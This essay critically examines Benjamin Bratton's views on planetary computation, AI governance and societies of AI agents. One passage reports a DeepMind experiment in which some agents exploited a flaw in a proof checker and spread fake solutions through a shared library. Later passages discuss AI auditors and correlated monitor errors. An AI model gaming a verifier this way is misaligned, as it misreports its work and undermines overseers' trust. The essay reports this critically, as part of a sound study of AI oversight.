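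People still have to decide what such a map should show. To find cocoa farms with AlphaEarth, someone first has to identify some cocoa farms as examples. The model can then find similar squares, but it can't determine whether a new farm is a disaster for the forest or a family's only income. Ferraz, a scientist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, points out that ecologists still need models that detect meaningful ecological change and forecast how different kinds of management will affect biodiversity. Whole Earth Codec would need these abilities too.

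Forecasting has gone further for weather. Gardels, in *The Infrastructure Of Planetary Sapience*, presents Microsoft's Aurora as an early step towards Bratton's idea. Aurora, a model trained on more than a million hours of geophysical data, uses the recent state of the atmosphere or ocean to predict what comes next. Bodnar, Bruinsma, Lucic and colleagues (2025), in *A Foundation Model for the Earth System*, report that it did better than conventional forecasting systems on 92 per cent of the measures for ten-day weather forecasts and on 74 per cent of those for five-day air pollution forecasts. Officials can use such a forecast to see where a cyclone will probably land, but they still have to choose whom to evacuate first and whether to rebuild on the same coast.

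These results are good evidence that one model can learn from very different measurements of the Earth. Google's advertising business helped pay for AlphaEarth, though, which complicates Bratton's complaint. If companies stopped modelling consumers, someone else would have to fund the models he prefers.

### Viable for whom?

Bratton justifies this programme by its contribution to a "viable" planet, but he doesn't say precisely what that is. In Palladium's *Benjamin H. Bratton on Terraforming the World Order* (2021), he describes the terraforming project as an attempt to define it. His later essay for the Long Now Foundation asks for a "viable long term coupling of biosphere and technosphere", again without defining "viable". *Planetary Platform Automation* comes closer to a definition with Frank and colleagues' idea of a mature technosphere, which keeps both itself and the planet in balance.

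Very different planets could pass that test. One might support ten billion people living modestly, and another a few million people, with machines running most of it and forests growing over the old cities. A defender could reply that viability is only a minimum, since nobody can pursue any other value on a dead planet. That is true, but almost everyone already agrees that the planet should stay viable. They disagree about who gets to live well on it and who is sacrificed.

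Even a basic climate target depends on the answer. In *Safe and just Earth system boundaries*, Rockström, Gupta, Qin and colleagues (2023) set the limit at 1.5 °C of warming to keep the Earth system stable, but at 1 °C to also avoid significant harm to large numbers of people. The world had already passed 1 °C.

Geoengineering makes the conflict sharper. One proposal is to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. In simulations by Haywood, Jones, Bellouin and colleagues (2013), spraying only in the Northern Hemisphere caused drought in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, while spraying only in the Southern Hemisphere made the Sahel greener. But Jones, Haywood, Dunstone and colleagues (2017) found that southern spraying would also bring more tropical storms to the North Atlantic. Both plans would cool the Earth, but farmers in Niger could prefer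 the southern one and Caribbean islanders the northern one, and calling either plan viable doesn't settle whose interests should come first.

Bratton's account also gives future machines a stake in what AI is for, but he insists that he isn't proposing to replace people. In the 2025 talk, he says that the arrival of advanced AI doesn't mean humans are "irrelevant" or "replaceable", and doesn't suggest our extinction. The Long Now essay likewise denies that his account implies humanity's disappearance.

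These statements show that Bratton doesn't want people gone, but they don't commit him to keeping them. His theory can fail to imply extinction without ruling it out. However, in the same essay he calls humans "the medium not the message" and describes abstract intelligence as the real actor. In the talk, he also admires James Lovelock's calm acceptance that non-biological intelligence may succeed our own, and says there is no reason the story "would or should end with us". If intelligence is what matters, a planet of brilliant machines might count as a success. Bratton could rule that out by making the welfare of living people a condition of viability. That would mean directing AI by a human value, which is awkward for his position but doesn't defeat it. Even guaranteeing humanity's survival wouldn't protect any particular group of humans, such as those farmers in Niger.

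### The price of intelligence

Bratton is more candid than many AI enthusiasts about the technology's physical toll. *Planetary Sapience* calls for a "sober reckoning" with the infrastructure of computing, from African mines to undersea cables, and says this reckoning should separate essential uses from trivial ones.

The International Energy Agency, in *Energy and AI* (2025), estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's consumption. It expected their use to more than double to around 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI as the main cause. The share varies widely from place to place. In Ireland, data centres used 22 per cent of metered electricity in 2024, according to the Central Statistics Office.

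Figures like these can't separate essential uses from trivial ones, because companies usually report electricity by site or in total, not by purpose. A climate simulation and an advertising auction may run in the same building. Some of the uses that Bratton favours need very little energy. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts says that its AI model, AIFS, uses about a thousand times less energy to produce a forecast than its conventional model does. That leaves out the energy used to train AIFS, which learned from decades of weather records that conventional models helped to produce. So the turn to ecological computing might need only a small part of the data centres that companies are now building, and it gives little reason to build the rest.

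Gardels hopes that Google's Suncatcher plan, which would put solar-powered computers in orbit, will let computing grow "without further depleting Earth's resources". But the chips, solar panels and rockets would still have to come from Earth.

Bratton's own defence of the toll of synthetic intelligence is stranger. He says anyone weighing it must also consider the toll of natural intelligence, which includes the "mountains of gore" in human prehistory. Nobody can undo that harm now, whether or not anyone builds another data centre, but people living beside a proposed one can still object to its noise, water use or effect on their electricity bills.

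## How does he think AI should be governed?

Bratton doubts that legislatures can control AI from the outside. In 2026 he turned to how AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with some independence) work with people and each other. He wants these working arrangements to have built-in checks, as a court or a constitution does.

### Politics and governance

In the essay that the Long Now Foundation published, Bratton defines politics as the contest over power and its symbols, and governance as the ability of any complex system, including a society, to sense its own condition, model it and act on itself in response. An election is an example of politics. An electricity grid governs itself in this sense when sensors measure the load, software predicts the evening peak and operators start another power station. Bratton concludes that planetary-scale computation already does much of the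 governing, so people are wrong to picture it as something for political institutions to supervise from above.

Climate forecasts are his main example of a recursive simulation, a model that changes what it models. In 2018 the IPCC reported, from model scenarios, that holding warming to 1.5 °C would mean cutting carbon dioxide emissions to net zero by about 2050. The British government asked its climate advisers what this implied for the country, and in June 2019 Parliament changed the country's 2050 target from an 80 per cent cut in emissions to net zero. Modellers who project future emissions now have to account for that law, so the earlier simulations have altered the later ones.

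Bratton calls this an "extraordinary agency to give simulations". In the "After Alignment" lecture he goes further and describes climate politics as an attempt to make scientific simulations "sovereign actors". The British case doesn't show simulations acting as sovereigns. The models supplied a date for stopping at 1.5 °C, but people had chosen that limit, and Parliament could have voted the target down.

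Recursion also makes a model harder to check. Bratton thinks correct predictions show that a simulation is accurate, but if people prevent a disaster because a model forecast it, the forecast will look wrong. Climate scientists can partly get around this. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake, Abbott and colleagues, 2020) examined 17 projections made between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched the warming that followed, and 14 did once the researchers corrected for differences between the assumed and actual emissions and other influences on the climate.

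Models of people are harder to correct. In *To Predict and Serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran a predictive policing algorithm on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. It would have sent officers mainly to poorer, non-white neighbourhoods where they already made many arrests, although survey data suggested that drug use was spread across the city. More officers would make more arrests there, and the next forecast, based on those arrests, would seem to confirm the last. The system counts as governance under Bratton's definition because it senses, models and acts, whether or not it governs well.

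### The case against relying on regulation

*The Five Stages Of AI Grief* contains most of Bratton's case against AI policy. He argues that governing AI is straightforward if it is only the latest digital tool, but that if it is a new phase in the evolution of intelligence, taming it through policy may be "aspirational", and a state that controls its AI companies still won't control AI in the long run. He expects governments to change, and thinks AI may overhaul or absorb them before they can direct it. He calls the belief that governments can direct AI "political solutionism", by analogy with the belief that every problem has a technical fix.

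He says governments could write treaties about nuclear weapons because they clearly understood the weapons' destructive effects, whereas nobody yet knows what AI is or what it will do. Any intervention in AI will therefore have unintended consequences.

Governments made rules for nuclear weapons and ozone-destroying chemicals before scientists fully understood their effects. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo bomb to explode with the force of about 6 million tons of TNT, but it reached 15 million because they had misjudged how one form of lithium would behave. Researchers published the theory of nuclear winter only in 1983, fifteen years after the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals in 1987, while scientists were still settling the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole, and tightened it as they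 learned more. Uncertainty is a good reason to write rules that people can revise, and leaving AI alone has unintended consequences too.

Bratton is especially harsh about Europe. In the 2023 lecture Antikythera published, he accuses the European Union of "regulatory solutionism" and of passing laws about yesterday's problems. He thinks it is probably wrong to focus on the individual citizen's data after a pandemic, presumably because infections pass between people and one person's record shows little about how they spread. He satirizes the EU's approach in *The Myth of Blurope*, where he imagines a Europe that keeps its data out of the world's AI models. Its official street map steers people into canals, and the young debate whether the continent is real. Antikythera calls the scenarios in this collection "provocations, not prescriptions".

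European data protection law organises its rights around individuals, but it covers personal data, so it hardly affects data about soil moisture or birdsong, which Bratton thinks matters more. European law also deals with units larger than the citizen. The Digital Services Act makes the biggest platforms assess their effects on elections and public health, and the AI Act of 2024 makes developers of the most capable general-purpose models assess "systemic" risks. Bryson (2024) argues in *Human experience and AI regulation* that these laws may well help if governments enforce them properly.

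Bratton finds European policy too individualistic. *AI Policy for Whom?*, by Ericson, Carli and colleagues, makes a similar criticism of the AI Act, but argues that policy should put justice and collective welfare ahead of growth. Bratton's observation about individual data would support this case for different regulation as well as it supports his doubts about regulating at all.

He also dismisses citizens' assemblies, which he describes as polling people's "wants" and "don't wants" and feeding the answers into a process that nobody controls. The French climate convention of 2019–20 did something more useful. The government gave 150 people chosen by lot the target of cutting emissions by at least 40 per cent from their 1990 level by 2030, and asked how to do so fairly. They questioned experts for months and made 149 proposals, many of which the government later weakened or dropped. That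 failure to follow through was serious, but the convention did consider who should bear the cost, a question that nobody can settle with a climate model.

### Many minds instead of one

Bratton's alternative begins with a prediction about advanced AI. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, published in *Science* in March 2026, Evans and colleagues reject the idea that it will be a single mind that improves itself until it surpasses everyone. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence were social. Primate intelligence grew with group size, language let each generation build on the last, and writing and bureaucracy stored knowledge outside any one person's head. A Sumerian scribe, for example, could keep the grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy.

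The article also relies on an experiment by Kim, Lai, Scherrer and colleagues (2026). In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, they studied DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models that write out long reasoning before they answer. On 8,262 problems, they compared this reasoning with what ordinary chat models wrote. The reasoning models more often asked and answered their own questions, switched perspective and reconciled conflicting views.

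To test whether the conversation helped, Kim and colleagues altered a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 while it worked on Countdown puzzles, which involve combining given numbers to reach a target. When they strengthened an internal feature linked to expressions of surprise or realisation, such as "Oh!", accuracy rose from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent. They also trained small models with rewards for correct answers but not for conversational habits, and those habits still increased. One model first trained on dialogues reached about 38 per cent accuracy after 40 training steps, compared with 28 per cent for a version first trained on monologues.

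So a model seems to solve problems better when it simulates a debate, but this is weaker evidence about societies, because a single model generated every voice. Bratton himself warns in *Agentworld* that a model's written reasoning is not a transcript of the activity inside it. The experiments also measured accuracy on tasks such as number puzzles, which doesn't show whether a group is free of corruption.

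*Agentworld* calls the single-mind scenario a "category error" because evolution offers no precedent for it. But evolution also offers no precedent for minds that can copy themselves exactly, and Evans and colleagues stress that AI agents can. Ten thousand copies of one model could be counted as a society but might behave much more like a single actor. Having many members also doesn't make a society safe for outsiders, since constant quarrels among humans did little to protect chimpanzees as humans took over most of the planet.

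### Roles, auditors and rapid diffusion

Developers now align models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child, and doubt that it can work for billions of agents. They propose "institutional alignment", in which agents would have roles like those in a courtroom. A courtroom works because the roles of judge, lawyer and juror are well defined, whoever fills them.

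Some of those agents would be auditors. A labour department's AI might check whether a company's hiring program disadvantages one group of applicants, and a court's AI might check whether the executive's risk assessments meet constitutional standards. Private systems would also check the government's, and people would hold some of the roles. The alternative, in the article's example, is a financial regulator sending business graduates with spreadsheets to catch collusion among AI trading systems.

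The *Agentworld* brief argues that markets can't govern AI alone. Prices coordinate buyers and sellers without anyone in charge, but people can't settle guilt or sickness by trading, so societies also have courts and public health programmes. The brief also supports organised conflict, such as peer review or hiring people to attack one's own security. It proposes nesting institutions inside each other, so that one institution's reliable output becomes another's input.

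In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (September 2026), Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika brought the argument to Google DeepMind's new institute. They suggest that general AI may arrive as a society of agents that can do more together than any one model. According to Neely (2026), in *Agent networks*, the essay describes an agent as a temporary assembly of models, memories and tools. It attributes a network's intelligence to its rules, precedents and feedback, which often let a well-organised group outperform a nominally smarter model.

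Bratton also promotes "diffusionism". Antikythera's summary of his March 2026 talk *The Singularity Will Not Be Singular* defines this as the view that cheap, widespread general intelligence will be disruptive but overwhelmingly good in the long run. According to the summary, hospitals and law firms change more slowly than models do, and each profession adopts the same AI abilities at its own pace and fails in its own way. Bratton infers that institutions should adapt to AI through use, "rather than pre-coordination from above". This is reasonable for a drafting tool in a law office, where someone can usually see a bad result and correct it, but much less so where the first serious mistake could be irreversible.

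### Do agents keep each other honest?

Google DeepMind researchers saw both parts of what Bratton describes when they had 100 agents work on 71 mathematical conjectures. tbreak reports that one agent found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs, and that fake solutions spread through a shared library to the remaining problems in 27 minutes. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* adds that about a quarter of the agents objected without being asked. One confirmed the flaw, declined to use it, warned the others and filed a bug report.

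The rules locked each problem to whoever submitted first, and the objectors could not reopen it, so honest agents ran out of work while those that cheated got credit. Bratton could fairly cite this as support, since better rules might have changed the result without changing the agents.

The shared library is harder to reconcile with his views. He argues in *Agentworld* that agents gain abilities faster and with fewer resources by drawing on a common knowledge base than by each improving alone, but in this case the shared library spread the fakes.

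Bratton calls alignment an "outcome of contact", but the cheating also spread through contact. An auditor who arrived half an hour after it began to spread would have found hardly any open problems left to protect.

Groups of agents might also neglect problems that a single agent would handle. Psychologists call the human version diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to someone else. *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) describes an experiment in which students heard over an intercom what seemed to be another participant having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else could hear, 85 per cent reported it before the sound cut out, compared with 31 per cent of those who thought four others were listening.

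If agents behave similarly, adding auditors could make each one less careful. Naming one agent as safety lead might help, and would fit Bratton's emphasis on roles. Giving the whole team a safety specification before it starts might also help, but it would involve a small amount of the pre-coordination he wants to avoid.

Auditors also need to make different mistakes from one another. If two auditors each miss a proportion $p$ of faults, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss the same fault is

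$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

If two auditors each miss 10 per cent of faults and their errors are uncorrelated, both will miss one fault in a hundred. With a correlation of 0.5, both will miss 5.5 in a hundred, so the second auditor is much less useful. Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time.

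Bratton addresses this danger in *Agentworld*, which warns that a monoculture of agents looks stable just before its members all fail together. It recommends agents that share a way of making decisions but differ in how they model the world. It doesn't say how to measure that difference. An auditor and the system it audits might be too similar even if they come from different companies.

### Who gives the system its authority?

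Bratton's definition of governance raises a worry about who chooses the goals, because a system can sense, model and act on people who never agreed to them. A thermostat, for example, can keep a room at 19 °C, but someone has to choose that temperature. Halpern raises the same worry in *A Government of Agents*, which describes a new class of AI platforms that treat the planet as a laboratory and politics as automated bureaucracy.

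He acknowledges in *Agentworld* that legitimacy is an "acute" problem when agents are opaque and too fast for people to oversee each decision. He proposes building institutions that oversee other institutions, but then someone has to authorise the overseeing institutions.

The courtroom comparison leaves out part of the difficulty, which is that a judge's ruling binds people because the law gave that judge the post and lets the losing side appeal. The same verdict from an equally capable person without the post would have no legal force. Neely makes a related objection to the September essay, accepting that a person or a machine might fill a role equally well but insisting that a named person must own the whole system.

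In 2024, a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay after its chatbot misinformed a passenger about refunds for bereavement fares, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. If many companies' agents had been involved, the passenger might not have known whom to sue. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly while nobody can settle disputes between them, and asks whether an injured person could reach anyone with the authority to remedy the harm. Civic AI's *Pack 6* proposes limits that Bratton's brief lacks, including a named authority that can shut a system down and a date on which the system expires or comes up for review.

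The *Science* article's constitutional checks would help, but they fit awkwardly with Bratton's earlier doubts about policy. An AI auditor can look for hidden disadvantage in hiring only because American law already forbids some of it. The Supreme Court ruled in 1971 that an employer's test could be illegal even if the employer meant no harm. The ruling also answers Bratton's complaint that AI ethics blames every bad outcome on someone's bad intentions.

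One can reconcile most of this. Bratton mainly objected to the idea that legislation alone could steer AI from outside, and Evans and colleagues say technical protocols may matter as much as laws. His co-authors may also account for some of the change. But the article proposes that government auditors have "explicitly invested values", namely transparency, equity and due process. Those are human values, and people would have to agree on them before the auditors started work. If Bratton accepts that for auditors, he needs a reason to resist it for the systems they audit.

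### One planet and many cultures

The philosopher Yuk Hui offers the best-known alternative to a single planetary account of technology. In *The Question Concerning Technology in China* (2016), he uses "cosmotechnics" to mean the way technical activity joins a culture's idea of the cosmos to its idea of how to live. One of his examples is the butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*, whose knife stays sharp for nineteen years because he follows the gaps in the ox instead of hacking at bone, and whose skill is also a lesson in how to live. Hui concludes that cultures don't simply have more or less of the same technology, and he hopes for several technological futures.

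In his reply in the Long Now Foundation's essay, Bratton criticises cosmotechnics without naming Hui. He thinks computing looks alike everywhere because of "artificial convergent evolution", not because one culture has imposed itself on the rest. He accuses the most extreme pluralists of treating China and the West as fixed civilisations, each with an essential approach to technology. He says peoples will live in "conjoined futures" even if their pasts were separate.

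The charge that Hui treats civilisations as fixed doesn't fit him well, since he also rejects a simple return to tradition. "Convergent evolution" is also the wrong term for what happened. It describes similar traits that evolved separately, such as the eyes of octopuses and vertebrates, but China and Europe built their computing largely from shared designs and suppliers. The similarities therefore look like the result of common descent and a good deal of market power. Bratton himself writes that fewer than a dozen companies hold the chip supply chain together.

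Bratton is right that cultures can share a technique, but they can still govern it differently. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, used standard machine learning to build speech recognition for te reo Māori, but kept control of the recordings because it regards itself as their guardian. *Agentworld* allows for such cases, saying that agent institutions can't be culturally neutral and have to accommodate different legal and religious traditions. Bratton expects the institutions to reshape those traditions in return, and doesn't say whether a community could refuse.

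Jonathan Blake and Nils Gilman, who have both worked at the Berggruen Institute, give a more definite answer in *Children of a Modest Star* (2024). They propose "planetary subsidiarity", the principle that each problem should go to the smallest institution that can deal with it effectively. Planetary bodies would handle problems such as pandemics and changes to the atmosphere, while countries and localities would keep the rest. For example, a planetary body might limit total emissions and leave a city to choose between trams and electric buses.

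Their plan would require states to give up powers they guard closely, and deciding which problems are planetary is itself a political fight. But it deals with authority more directly than Bratton's, because it starts with the question of which body should have the right to decide. If anyone proposed to cool the Earth by spraying one hemisphere, a planetary body for the atmosphere would have to choose between the farmers in Niger and the Caribbean islanders, but both groups would at least know whose decision it was.
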